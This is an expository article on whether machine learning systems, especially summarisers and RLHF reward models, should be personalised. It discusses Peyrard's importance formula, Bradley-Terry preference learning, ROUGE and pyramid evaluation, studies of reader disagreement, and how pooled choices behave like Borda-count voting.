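# Personalised and subjective objectives in machine learning: when one model for everyone falls short

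## What is the case against one model for everyone?

Most machine learning systems optimise one objective for all their users. A developer trains a single model, called a shared or global model, on data from many people and uses it for everyone in the same way. A personalised model's output depends on information about the particular user. This difference hardly matters when a task has one right answer, but it can matter a good deal in a task like summarisation, where two readers may want different things from the same text.

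In *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019) expected that a "one-fits-all" model trained on feedback from many users would fail at summarisation. They thought this approach might work for machine translation, because what the model learns carries over to new texts. In summarisation, however, the importance of a piece of information depends on the topic or the user. For example, the fact that Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy matters more in a summary of the assassination than in a summary of Kennedy's childhood. It also matters more to a reader who has never heard of the assassination than to one who has spent years studying its political background.

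The argument grew out of a practical difficulty. A choice between two outputs carries only one bit of information, and a translation system that Sokolov and colleagues built in 2016 needed hundreds of thousands of such choices, from a simulated user, before it converged. No real reader will make that many, so a developer who needs them has to pool the choices of many people, which is safe only if those people want roughly the same thing. *APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018) introduced a summariser that needs only about ten choices from one person. The paper argued for it on the grounds of human effort, because people have to write the summaries that most systems train on, and one simple evaluation had taken 3,000 hours of work. Subjectivity entered the argument only in 2019, the year Gao and colleagues concluded that a summariser should learn from very few answers by one person.

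Sparck Jones (1998) had already argued in *Automatic summarising* that a summariser has to respond to its input, its purpose and the output it should produce. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) lists the factors she placed under each. The purpose is "tied" if the developer knows who will use the summary, for what and when, and "floating" if not. Someone may use a summary to decide whether to read a text, to avoid reading it, or to refresh their memory of it. A few cues are enough to refresh a reader's memory, but someone who will never open the original needs its findings in full.

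### The steps of the argument

The Kennedy passage combines four claims: importance varies with the topic, it varies with the user, a shared model cannot capture this variation, and feedback can. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true.

Importance almost undeniably varies with the topic. Refuting this would require a fixed ranking of facts that yields good summaries whatever the documents are about. But a single rule can allow for the variation. *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries*, by Hong, Conroy and colleagues, describes FreqSum, a simple summariser that takes a word's share of the input as its importance and selects sentences whose words score highly on average. It applies the same rule to every topic, yet "Oswald" will score high in articles about Kennedy's assassination and low in articles about his schooldays. Topic dependence therefore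 counts against a shared model only if models trained across topics do worse on a new topic than a model fitted to it, which has to be tested by experiment.

The claim that users differ in what they want needs more evidence, because two readers may choose different summaries by accident. One of them may have been tired, or the summaries may have been so similar that they chose at random. The claim would be false if people who read the same documents for the same purpose picked the same content, or if two readers disagreed no more often than one reader does when asked twice. Even if the claim is true, the differences may not matter much, since readers with different first choices may be nearly as happy with a compromise.

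A shared model can adapt to variation between topics, because it can identify the topic from the documents, but the documents don't show who the user is. If two people give the model the same ten articles, it receives the same input both times and has no basis for treating them differently, regardless of its size or how much data it was trained on. Where their ideal summaries differ, it cannot reliably produce both. The only remedy is to change the input. For example, a specialist can write "I know how Kennedy died, tell me about the politics" in the request, and a model that follows instructions can then use that information. This is steering, which means changing a model's output by stating the user's preferences in the prompt, without retraining. The claim that a shared model cannot follow the user is therefore true of a model that has been given no information about the user. The claim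 would be much weaker if steering worked as well as training on the person's feedback.

The remaining claim, that feedback can adapt a system to one person, would fail if the adapted summaries suited that person no better than general ones. It would also fail if they pleased strangers just as much, because the feedback would then have only fixed faults that everyone disliked. Earlier research gives some reason to doubt the claim. *Selection, Not Salience* (2026), a study of personal models for highlighting text, cites two bodies of work in which personal models are weaker than they look. In recommendation, offering everyone the most popular items is hard to beat. In summarisation, researchers using two measures called EGISES and PerSEval found that models without personalisation often scored higher than models with it.

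### Topic dependence and user dependence

The distinction between topic and user has a mathematical form, which Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, worked out a year before the Kennedy example appeared. Peyrard treats a text as a collection of small units of information, each with a share of the whole. Let d be a unit's share in the source documents and k its share in what the reader already knows. Peyrard then asks for a measure of importance that satisfies four conditions. Of two units equally prominent in the documents, the less familiar one should count for more. Of two equally familiar units, the one more prominent in the documents should count for more. The information in d and k should add up, and the weights should sum to one. Only one family of formulas meets all four:

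importance = (1/C) × d^α / k^β

Here α and β set how much prominence and novelty count, and C is the constant that makes the weights sum to one.

Suppose, in a simplified version of the Kennedy case, that the documents contain just two facts, the shooting and one other, and that α and β are both 1. In articles on the assassination, each fact has a share of 0.5. A newcomer is equally ignorant of both, so k is 0.5 for each and the shooting gets a weight of 0.5. A specialist knows the shooting far better, with k at 0.9 against 0.1 for the other fact, so its weight drops to 0.1. The weight is also 0.1 if the newcomer instead reads articles on Kennedy's childhood, in which the shooting has a share of only 0.1. The weight falls by the same amount in both cases, but a summariser can work out only the change in d from the articles, because they contain no information about k.

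Peyrard's score for a whole summary also depends partly on the reader. It rewards a summary for avoiding repetition, resembling the source documents and telling the reader something new. Repetition and resemblance can be computed from the texts alone, but novelty also requires k, what the reader already knows. A model shared by all readers must therefore either ignore novelty or assume one average reader for everybody. Peyrard notes that earlier summarisers did the latter, using a large collection of random news articles to stand in for what people know.

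In the Kennedy example, users differ in what they know, but Peyrard's k can also represent taste. A low value then marks a unit that the reader wants to hear about, whether or not they already know it. A shared model may therefore miss differences in taste as well as in knowledge. However, the weights are sometimes nearly equal across many units, and then many summaries of the same documents are equally good for the same reader. Two people who choose different summaries in such a case may value the same things.

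### Learning from choices

In the simplest kind of training, a developer shows a model inputs and the outputs it should give, such as English sentences and their German translations, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs are close to those. Somebody has to write the example outputs. For summaries or poems, recognising the better of two is often easier than writing a good one, so developers collect pairwise preferences, where a person sees two outputs and picks the one they prefer.

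To turn choices into numbers they mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score r and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two summaries have equal scores, a reader has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the higher-scored summary is about 73% with a gap of 1 and about 95% with a gap of 3. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so pairwise data can determine only the differences between scores, as the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. The data can show that a reader prefers the shorter summary, but not that the reader thinks both are bad.

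A reward model is a learned function that supplies such scores for outputs nobody has compared yet. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as the survey, describes the usual construction. Developers add a small layer to a language model so that it produces a single number for a prompt and a response. They then train it on pairs of responses so that the one a person chose scores higher than the one they rejected. This is the middle step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before it, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. After it, they let that model generate responses, score them with the reward model and make high-scoring responses more likely.

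The standard reward model takes in a prompt and a response, but no information about the person who made the choice. When preferences are pooled, two people with firm and opposite tastes look the same as one person who can't decide. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) extends the 2019 argument to chatbots, arguing that a reward function that doesn't distinguish between people is unlikely to be a good design where they are likely to disagree, as they are when training large language models.

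Translation shows when the omission is tolerable. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the Bradley-Terry formula to preferences between translations. Its simulated experiments replace human choices with preferences computed from each translation's similarity to a reference translation. That makes sense if all raters judge by the same standard of quality and differ only through error. Gao and colleagues deny that summarisation has such a standard.

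### How researchers score summaries

An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source, while an abstractive summary is written in new sentences. APRIL produces extractive summaries, whereas chatbots normally write abstractive ones. To score either kind automatically, researchers need a reference summary written by a person to serve as the standard.

The usual scoring method is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004). ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and other variants count longer or looser sequences. If the reference is "Oswald shot Kennedy in Dallas", the sentence "A gunman shot Kennedy in Dallas" contains four of its five words and three of its four word pairs, so it recalls 80% and 75%. "Oswald killed Kennedy in Dallas" recalls 80% and 50%. ROUGE-2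 therefore gives a higher score to the sentence that omits Oswald, which is the wrong result for a reader who wants to know who shot Kennedy.

Most of the classic summarisation results come from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of evaluations that the US standards agency NIST began in 2001. According to NIST's *DUC 2004*, the main multi-document task that year used 50 sets of about ten news articles each. NIST's assessors wrote short reference summaries with no focus beyond the documents themselves, and the systems' summaries were scored only with ROUGE. The field's best-known test therefore did not consider what any particular reader needed. Hong and colleagues call this kind of task generic summarisation because it assumes no query or information need.

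Other DUC tasks included the reader's needs in the input. One task in 2004 came with a question of the form "Who is X?", and assessors judged how well each summary answered it. NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* describes an update task in which the reader has already read a set of earlier articles and wants only what is new. Those earlier articles correspond to Peyrard's k. A shared model can handle such a task well because its input includes what the reader knows, but the imagined reader is the same for every system and every assessor.

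DUC dropped generic summarisation after 2004, but Hong and colleagues report that much of the research stayed with it. Gao and colleagues also ran their simulations on DUC data from 2001, 2002 and 2004, with an artificial user whose preferences followed ROUGE scores against the reference summaries. These simulations can test how fast a system learns from choices, but they cannot show that people's tastes differ, because the choices come from ROUGE scores rather than from people.

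ROUGE also captures little of what separates one summary from another. Hong and colleagues compared twelve systems on the 2004 data. The top six scored within 0.58 percentage points of each other on ROUGE-2, yet for any two of them, on average, no more than 17% of the sentences selected by either system were selected by both. Summaries with quite different contents can therefore get almost the same score, and the score doesn't indicate which of them a given reader would want.

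Newer measures have not solved this. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) rewrote summaries for a different audience and tested how a range of measures responded, including some that use a large language model as judge. Nearly all the measures either failed to react or moved the wrong way. No family of measures agreed better than chance with the preferences of expert readers who had a specific question and role in mind, and giving the measure a description of the reader did not reliably help. Good scores on such measures are therefore weak evidence that a shared model's readers want the same thing, or that a personalised model has given its readers what they want.

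### Other tasks with the same feature

Summarisation is the standard example, but the argument applies wherever the quality of an output depends on who receives it. A search for "jaguar" should return different pages to a zoologist and to someone shopping for a car, but the query alone doesn't reveal which of them is searching. Recommendation depends mostly on the user's taste. Whether a joke about a religion is offensive depends partly on who hears it, so a model that judges offensiveness has to favour some people's views over others'. Chat answers can differ in manner as well as content. Lambert gives the example of a user who panics about a presentation the next day. Some people would want a model to tell them briskly to practise and get some sleep, while others would want it to begin with sympathy.

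Arithmetic, by contrast, has the same answers for everyone. The product of 17 and 24 is 408, and a person who prefers another answer is mistaken. Checking facts is mostly like this too. Lambert contrasts choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which depends only on preference, with answering who is president of the United States. When a program can check the answer, developers can reward the model for being right and don't need preferences.

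Most tasks have some requirements that are the same for everyone and others that depend on the reader. Even translation, the 2019 argument's example of a shared task, sometimes depends on the reader, because German has a familiar and a formal word for "you" and an English sentence often doesn't show which one fits. A child and an accountant need different explanations of why 17 times 24 is 408, though the answer is the same for both. In a hundred-word summary of the Kennedy assassination, the date is right or wrong for every reader, but whether it is worth including depends on whether the reader already knows it.

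## Do people disagree about what is important in a text?

In studies since 1961, people asked to pick out the important parts of a text have repeatedly picked different parts. The reason is less clear. If the readers know or want different things, a shared model may serve some of them badly. But personalising it would help little if the text contains many parts of about equal importance or the readers chose carelessly.

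### Choosing sentences and paragraphs

The first summarising programs copied out the sentences that contained a text's most frequent words. *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences* (Rath, Resnick and Savage, 1961) compared such programs with people doing the same job. The programs' selections differed very little from one another. People's selections varied considerably more and had very little in common with the programs'. They still varied less than random selections would have, so the participants shared at least a loose idea of what was important.

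A companion paper, *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences* (Resnick, 1961), found that people agreed poorly both with each other and with their own earlier selections. Resnick suggested that an article may have many sets of sentences that represent it equally well, rather than a single best set. If so, much of the variation is harmless. Someone who would choose different sentences on another day has no firm preference for a personalised model to learn.

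People seem to be more reliable when they judge whole documents. Resnick and Savage (1964), in *The consistency of human judgments of relevance*, asked people whether documents were relevant to their general interests, showing them the citation, the keywords, an abstract or the full text. Their answers were consistent whichever version they saw, apart from some inconsistency with abstracts that the experimenters couldn't explain. So people may know quite well which articles they want to read without having a settled view of which sentences in them matter.

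Mitra, Singhal and Buckley (1997), in *Automatic Text Summarization by Paragraph Extraction*, repeated the comparison with larger pieces of text. They took 50 encyclopedia articles of 13 to 48 paragraphs and asked two people to extract the most important fifth of each article's paragraphs, or five paragraphs if that was more. On average, one person's extract covered only 46% of what the other had chosen. The opening paragraph raised this figure, since it usually defined the subject and both people often picked it. When the two extracts had just one paragraph in common, it was the opening one half the time.

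The experimenters also made random extracts that always included the opening paragraph. These overlapped with a human extract by about 31%, averaged over the two people, so the 46% overlap between the two people is above chance but not far above it. The best automatic method, taking the beginning of the article, had an average overlap of about 39%. Mitra and colleagues concluded that their more elaborate methods performed as well as a person because the best of these also reached about 46%. However, that number compares each automatic extract with whichever person's extract was closer to it. On the fairer average over both people, the people agreed with each other more than with any of the programs.

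Mitra and colleagues traced the disagreement to the length limit. Their participants first marked every paragraph that seemed important and then had to drop some of them, and many of these decisions were close. This fits Resnick's suggestion that many selections can be equally good. But no participant made two extracts of the same article, so we can't tell how much of the 54% was arbitrary.

### Turning disagreement into weights

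Comparing sentences or paragraphs can exaggerate disagreement, because two different sentences may contain the same fact. The pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, compares facts instead. As Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) explain in *The Pyramid Method*, several people summarise the same documents in their own words. Annotators then divide the summaries into content units, which are pieces of meaning no longer than a clause, and match the units that mean the same thing. A unit's weight is the number of writers who included it. In one example, six people summarised articles about an industrial espionage dispute between General Motors and Volkswagen. All six wrote that the executive José Ignacio López had left GM for VW, so that fact has weight 6. Only three wrote that he left in March 1993, so the date has weight 3.

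To score a new summary, the annotators add up the weights of its units and divide by the highest total possible for that number of units. Suppose four writers produced two units with a weight of 4 and four units with a weight of 3. The best summary with four units contains both of the 4s and any two of the 3s, for a total of 14. There are six ways to choose the two 3s, so six different summaries get a perfect score. A summary that replaces one of the 3s with a unit that only one writer mentioned scores 12/14, or 0.86.

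The pyramid method is named for the usual pattern of weights, with a few facts at the top that every writer includes and many at the bottom that only one does. This variation makes a single reference summary unreliable. Nenkova and colleagues collected ten summaries for each of three sets of news articles and scored some against others. One summary's score ranged from about 0.3 to almost 0.8 depending on which summary was the reference. They also compared pairs of summaries to judge which was better or whether the two were about equal. Using one reference instead of nine changed the result 35% of the time. With five references this fell to 10%, so judgments based on five writers are fairly stable.

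A stable average gives a shared model a target, but it may not suit any particular reader. A fact with a weight of 1 may be one writer's odd choice, or it may matter a lot to one kind of person. If only one of six writers is a specialist, a fact that only specialists care about can't have a weight above 1. The weights are based on the assumption that all the writers are equally good at summarising and, like pooled preferences, they don't depend on who made each choice.

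### What experts want a summary to answer

Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, asked 18 experts which questions a summary should answer. The questions were general, such as what the main outcome of a study was. Physicians rated questions for reports of clinical trials, while graduate students and academics rated them for meeting transcripts, the related-work sections of papers on language processing, and the discussion sections of astrophysics papers. Each expert rated every question for their kind of text from 1 (leave it out) to 5 (answer it among the first) and gave a short reason.

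The researchers then compared the experts' rankings in pairs. A rank correlation of 1 means two people put the questions in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and a negative value means the orders are partly reversed. The table shows the average correlation for each kind of text, along with two comparisons between experts and language models.

| Kind of text | Experts | Questions | Experts with each other | Models' summaries with experts | GPT-4o's ratings with experts |
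|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 5 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Clinical trials | 3 | 21 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Language-processing papers | 5 | 14 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Astrophysics papers | 5 | 13 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Experts agreed most on meetings and clinical trials, which probably have firmer conventions about what a summary contains. Few people summarise related-work or discussion sections, so the experts had fewer conventions to follow there. In astrophysics, the correlations also varied widely between pairs (standard deviation 0.44). Some pairs agreed reasonably well, while others ranked the questions in partly opposite orders. The samples are small, and the figure for clinical trials comes from just three pairs of physicians.

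Some of this disagreement may come from the topic rather than the user. The experts rated questions for a whole kind of text, with an example answer from one randomly chosen document. An astrophysicist thinking of theoretical papers could rank the questions differently from one thinking of observational papers, even if they would agree about any given paper. The low correlations therefore don't show by themselves that readers want different things from the same text.

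### How language models choose

Trienes and colleagues inferred what language models treat as important from what the models leave out of shorter summaries. They had 13 models, released in 2023 and 2024, summarise each text in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. GPT-4o then wrote questions that these summaries answered, and the researchers grouped questions with the same meaning. A smaller model answered each question from the full text and split the answer into separate claims. Another model checked how many of those claims each summary supported. If even a ten-word summary answers a question, the summariser gives the answer high priority. In summaries of clinical trials, the focus of the study and the condition it treated appeared at ten words, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more.

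The researchers recorded which claims each model included and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a model summarised the same texts several times, its agreement with itself was about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other texts. Different models made broadly similar choices. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from different families, but larger and newer models tended to make choices closer to those of GPT-4o-mini. A user who dislikes one model's selection may therefore get much the same selection from another.

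The models' summaries matched the experts' ratings only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.24 across the four kinds of text. The best model reached 0.35, and a baseline that selected text at random got 0.22. Disagreement among the experts can't fully explain this, because for meetings and clinical trials they agreed with each other much better than the average model's summaries matched their ratings. But the experts were rating questions, and people who say a question is important may not answer it when they write a summary. The models showed a similar gap, as their own ratings correlated with the content of their summaries at only 0.33 on average.

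GPT-4o's ratings were much closer to the experts' than the summaries were. In astrophysics, the model's ratings correlated at 0.44 with the average expert, although the experts correlated at only 0.16 with each other. This is possible if the experts share a common view but each departs from it in a different direction, and the model's ratings reflect that common view. One set of ratings can then be the best available compromise without closely matching any expert's. However, the departures might be personal preferences or noise.

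### What readers highlight

Expert ratings are opinions about what other people need, while highlights show what readers mark for themselves. *Selection, Not Salience*, by Kazuki Nakayashiki and Keisuke Watanabe, uses data from their employer, Glasp, which makes a tool for highlighting web pages and sharing the highlights. Because many people often highlight the same article, the researchers could test whether a reader's own history predicted their choices better than the history of another reader of the same material. If it doesn't, the history may contain information about readers in general but none specific to that reader.

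Their first experiment was about choosing documents. For each of 489 readers, the researchers built a profile from passages the reader had highlighted. They used it to rank about 30 other documents, a mix of ones the reader later highlighted and ones highlighted only by people with overlapping reading. The score was average precision, which is 1 if all of the reader's documents come at the top of the list. The reader's own profile scored 0.529, and another reader's profile scored 0.360, a gap of 0.169. In a harder version, where the documents the reader hadn't highlighted closely resembled the reader's past highlights, the gap was still 0.119. So people differ in which documents they choose, and their past choices help predict their later ones.

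Personalisation failed in the other experiment, which was about choosing sentences within a document. A general method proposed ten sentences, and a personal model re-ordered them by their similarity to the reader's past highlights. When GPT-5.5 proposed the sentences without information about the reader, the personal order was worse than the original one by about 0.05. When the sentences were ones that other readers had highlighted, the personal order was worse than ordering by popularity by 0.118. GPT-5.5 was also poor at predicting highlights. Its ten sentences included 25% of a reader's highlights, compared with 30% for the first ten sentences of the article and 41% for the ten most popular with other readers. *Selection, Not Salience* used one untuned prompt, so a better prompt might have improved the results.

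In a companion study, differences between readers showed up more clearly once the sentences that interested nobody were removed. *Personal Salience* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) again compared readers' own histories with those of others. The gap was only 0.017 when the task was to pick out a reader's highlights from all the sentences in an article, but it rose to 0.143 when the choice was limited to passages that at least one reader had already highlighted. Most sentences in an article interest nobody, and anyone's history can help a little to rule these out.

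Most of those differences concern subject matter. A person's own history did better than the other reader's by 0.212 when their interests were only moderately similar, but by 0.026 when their interests were nearly identical. Two people reading an article about a new drug might highlight different passages because one follows medicine and the other follows business. This is user dependence in the strict sense, since both have read the same document. A few words about the reader's interests might convey this kind of dependence.

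The sentence-level results can't rule out larger differences. Even the highlights of about 38 other readers predicted a person's highlights with an average precision of only 0.321, so neither the crowd nor the person's history accounts for most of what people mark. The rest may be chance, or may reflect things past highlights don't reveal. For example, a profile can show that someone is interested in economics, but not that they already know the economics in this article and are reading it for the politics. People also highlight for reasons that have little to do with summarising, such as saving a good quotation. Users of a highlighting tool may also not be typical readers.

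### Why two readers choose differently

Some disagreement comes from vague instructions. Trienes and colleagues told their experts to imagine a summary for "a typical reader in this field", without saying what that reader knew. Two of the five astrophysicists gave the lowest rating to a question about a study's wider context because experts could supply the context themselves, while another gave it a 4 because context is important. They may have imagined different readers rather than disagreed about what a given reader needs. On a question about the challenges a study identifies, one expert gave a 5, noting that these make up the main body of a discussion section, and another gave a 1, thinking that only readers of the full paper would need them. The first seems to have rated what the section contains and the second what a summary should keep. Clearer instructions would remove much of this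 disagreement, and a developer who knows the intended reader can describe that reader to a shared model.

People also disagree because they read for different purposes. One physician rated the way a trial selects and divides its participants as low in importance because the procedure is fairly standard. Another rated it 4 because it is crucial for judging whether the study is valid. Someone checking the quality of the evidence needs such details, while someone who quickly wants to know whether a drug works can skip them. The same person may read for either purpose on different days, so a system that learns a fixed profile of each user could misjudge what matters to them even with plenty of feedback.

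Readers with the same purpose and clear instructions can still differ in what they already know. In Peyrard's formula, k is this prior knowledge and d is a fact's share of the documents. The weights below extend the earlier comparison of a newcomer and a specialist from two facts about the Kennedy assassination to four, again with α and β both equal to 1.

| Fact | d | k, newcomer | Weight, newcomer | k, specialist | Weight, specialist |
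|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oswald shot Kennedy | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Jack Ruby shot Oswald | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| A commission investigated | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Lyndon Johnson took office | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

For the specialist, the shooting gets 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and each of the other facts gets 0.2/0.1, or 2. Dividing these values by their total, about 6.57, gives the weights in the table.

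Suppose a summary has room for two facts, and each reader picks the two with the highest weights, choosing at random when there is a tie. The newcomer always picks the shooting and one of the other three facts, while the specialist picks two of the other three. On average, a newcomer and a specialist share 33% of their choices. Because of the ties, two newcomers share only 67%, and so do two specialists. A single newcomer who chooses twice also repeats only 67% of their choices on average, without having been careless or changed their mind.

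Half of the 67% disagreement would occur even between readers with identical knowledge, so the 33% agreement alone doesn't show that the two readers want almost entirely different summaries. The newcomer doesn't care which of the three minor facts the summary contains, but leaving out the shooting would be a real loss. Peyrard measures how much freedom a text allows in choosing facts by the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are all equal. With four facts the maximum is 2 bits, and the newcomer's weights have an entropy of about 1.92, so nearly every choice is almost as good as any other.

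Peyrard's experiments support the formula as a general account of importance, but they don't test whether it works for individuals. Peyrard treated words as the units of information and compared the formula's scores with pyramid scores for over a hundred summarising systems. For ordinary summaries, the rank correlation was 0.294, against 0.225 for the best alternative. For updates, where k (prior knowledge) came from articles the imagined reader had already seen, it was 0.211 against 0.205. The advantage was smaller in this task, even though prior knowledge had a real source. In both tasks, k was the same for every reader. Peyrard suggested learning a personal k from one person's judgements on many topics, but left this for later work.

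### Telling noise from a stable difference

When two people choose differently once, the result looks the same whether they have different preferences or have both chosen partly at random. The way to separate these is to ask each person again and see how well they agree with themselves. If the random errors on different occasions are unrelated and both people are equally reliable, a standard correction from psychology estimates how far their underlying views agree:

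underlying agreement ≈ agreement between two people / agreement of one person with themselves

The correction can change the meaning of a result. The astrophysicists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.16 with each other. If each of them had rated the questions again and their new ratings had correlated with their old ones at only 0.2, the underlying agreement would be 0.16/0.2, or 0.8, which would mean they held nearly the same views but reported them very unreliably. If that correlation had been 0.9, the underlying agreement would be about 0.18, and the differences between them would be real. Trienes and colleagues didn't report repeat ratings by the experts, so either is possible. The same problem affects APRIL's user study and later studies in which judges rate personalised answers, wherever nobody judges the same thing twice.

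Resnick's 1961 experiment did test whether the same person chose consistently, and the low consistency makes noise or near-ties a serious explanation for disagreement over sentences. The best evidence for stable differences concerns whole documents. In *Trait, Not State*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) searched 191,223 Glasp accounts and found 405 people who had highlighted regularly for at least a year. Of these, 360 had enough data to build a profile from their first six months. They tested whether each person's profile picked out that person's later documents better than the profiles of others with similar interests did. Its advantage was 0.188 in the following month and 0.180 after six to twelve months. The 212 people with data for both periods showed no detectable decline, and the uncertainty range excluded a loss of more than about 15%.

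About 90% of the advantage remained when the researchers excluded every site in the original profile, so these people were not just returning to the same websites. The newsletters and people they followed may have kept leading them to similar articles, and the data can't separate that influence from their own taste. Either way, the differences last too long to be random. But they are differences in which documents people choose to read, and someone with a lasting interest in Kennedy may still have no fixed opinion about which facts belong in a summary of his assassination.

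Testing this directly is difficult because reading a text changes what the reader knows. A newcomer who summarises the articles on the assassination, then summarises them again a month later, already knows about the shooting the second time, so k is higher and they may sensibly leave it out. Their two summaries can therefore differ even if their judgement is perfectly reliable. An experimenter can ask them to choose for someone who hasn't read the articles, but that no longer measures what they want for themselves. Comparing a person's choices across different texts, as the Glasp studies do, avoids a second reading but can detect only preferences that carry over between texts.

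## What is lost when one model learns from everyone's preferences?

Readers who want different things from a text may lose a lot or very little by sharing a model. The model may pick an output that is worse on average than another it could have picked, which better training might correct. But even the output that is best on average can disappoint some readers, because no single output suits everyone.

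### Why more data does not remove the error

Suppose a model has to predict how much a reader will value a summary. Let x be everything the model sees, namely the documents and the summary. Let u be the reader and v(x, u) the value of the summary to that reader. A shared model's prediction, f(x), can't depend on u. Its average squared error has two parts:

E[(v(x, u) − f(x))²] = E[(f(x) − m(x))²] + E[Var(v(x, u) | x)]

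E is the average over inputs and readers, and m(x) is the average value that readers place on the summary. The formula comes from writing the error as (v − m) + (m − f) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because, for any given x, the readers' deviations from m(x) cancel out.

The best shared prediction is therefore m(x), the average over users, which makes the first part zero. The second part is the variance between users, which doesn't depend on f. More data and a larger model can bring f closer to m, but they can't reduce this variance.

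For example, suppose 60% of the readers of some articles are newcomers, who value summary A at 1 and summary B at 0. The other 40% are specialists, who value A at 0 and B at 10. The best shared prediction is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. The prediction for B is off by 4 for every newcomer and by 6 for every specialist, so its average squared error is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24, no matter how many more ratings are collected.

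If the model's input includes the reader's group, the error drops to zero. Partial information reduces it. Suppose readers can tick a box to show that they already know the subject, and 80% of each group answer correctly. The error for B then falls to about 15.6, the variance that remains among readers who gave the same answer.

A better prediction doesn't always lead to a better choice, though. Among readers who leave the box empty, 14% are still specialists, so A is worth 0.86 to them on average and B is worth 1.43. The best policy is therefore to give everyone B, as it was without the box. If 90% of each group answer correctly, only 7% of those who leave the box empty are specialists. A is then worth 0.93 to them on average and B is worth 0.69, so the model should give them A.

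### What the choices leave out

Developers usually record which option people choose, not how much they value each one. If every reader picks the summary they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If training maximises this score with no other constraint, everyone gets A. The table compares this policy with others.

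| Policy | Value to newcomers | Value to specialists | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Everyone gets B | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Readers who tick the box get B, others A (90% answer correctly) | 0.9 | 9 | 4.14 |
| Everyone gets their own favourite | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |

A model trained on pooled choices achieves a mean value of 0.6, which is 4 points below the best possible. It loses 3.4 of those points because it gives everyone the wrong summary. A developer could recover these with a shared model by asking readers for ratings on a common scale. Only the remaining 0.6 points require knowing who the reader is.

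Averaging these values assumes that they can be compared between people. That is reasonable if the values measure something like minutes of work saved. If they measure only strength of feeling, a specialist's 10 may be no stronger than a newcomer's 1. Dividing all the specialists' values by 20 wouldn't change any reader's choice, but it would make A the better shared summary, with a mean of 0.6 against 0.2. The advantage of giving each reader their favourite doesn't depend on this assumption, because no reader does worse than with either shared summary.

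The same 60/40 data could also come from readers who are all alike. Suppose each slightly prefers A, with a score 0.41 above B's, and chooses with the random error that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Each reader then picks A 60% of the time, and so does the group. In this case, giving everyone A is the right policy, and personalisation would not improve on it.

We could tell these cases apart by asking the same people again. The newcomers and specialists would repeat their choices every time, while the identical readers would do so only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

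### Pooled training as an election

With more than two outputs, pooled choices no longer amount to a simple majority vote. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied reward models trained on choices that depend on "hidden context", meaning something outside the model's input, such as who is choosing. They proved that such a model ranks outputs by Borda count, an output's average chance of winning against the alternatives. The term comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

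The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model flexible enough to give any output any score. Under these conditions, the ranking of two outputs can depend on which other outputs the developer includes. Suppose the developer adds a third summary, C, which is a badly edited version of B. Newcomers rank the summaries A, B, C from best to worst, while specialists rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each summary wins.

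| Summary | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B and nobody likes C best. If the developer had added a badly edited version of A instead, A would have stayed ahead. People can also exploit the rule by lying. If the newcomers claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins again.

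Borda count takes little account of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it in effect replaces the value a person places on an output with that output's rank among all the outputs the person could have had. B ranks first for specialists and A ranks first for newcomers, so a 10 and a 1 count the same. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little trouble but may deprive poorer students of the chance to afford college. A model trained on numerical ratings would instead learn the average value and keep mentioning the grant. However, the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences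 could be dangerous.

Pooled choices give the same ranking as average value if people's deviations from the average value of each output are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every output. The newcomers and specialists break this condition because they differ far more about B than about A. No method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous choices, even with unlimited data.

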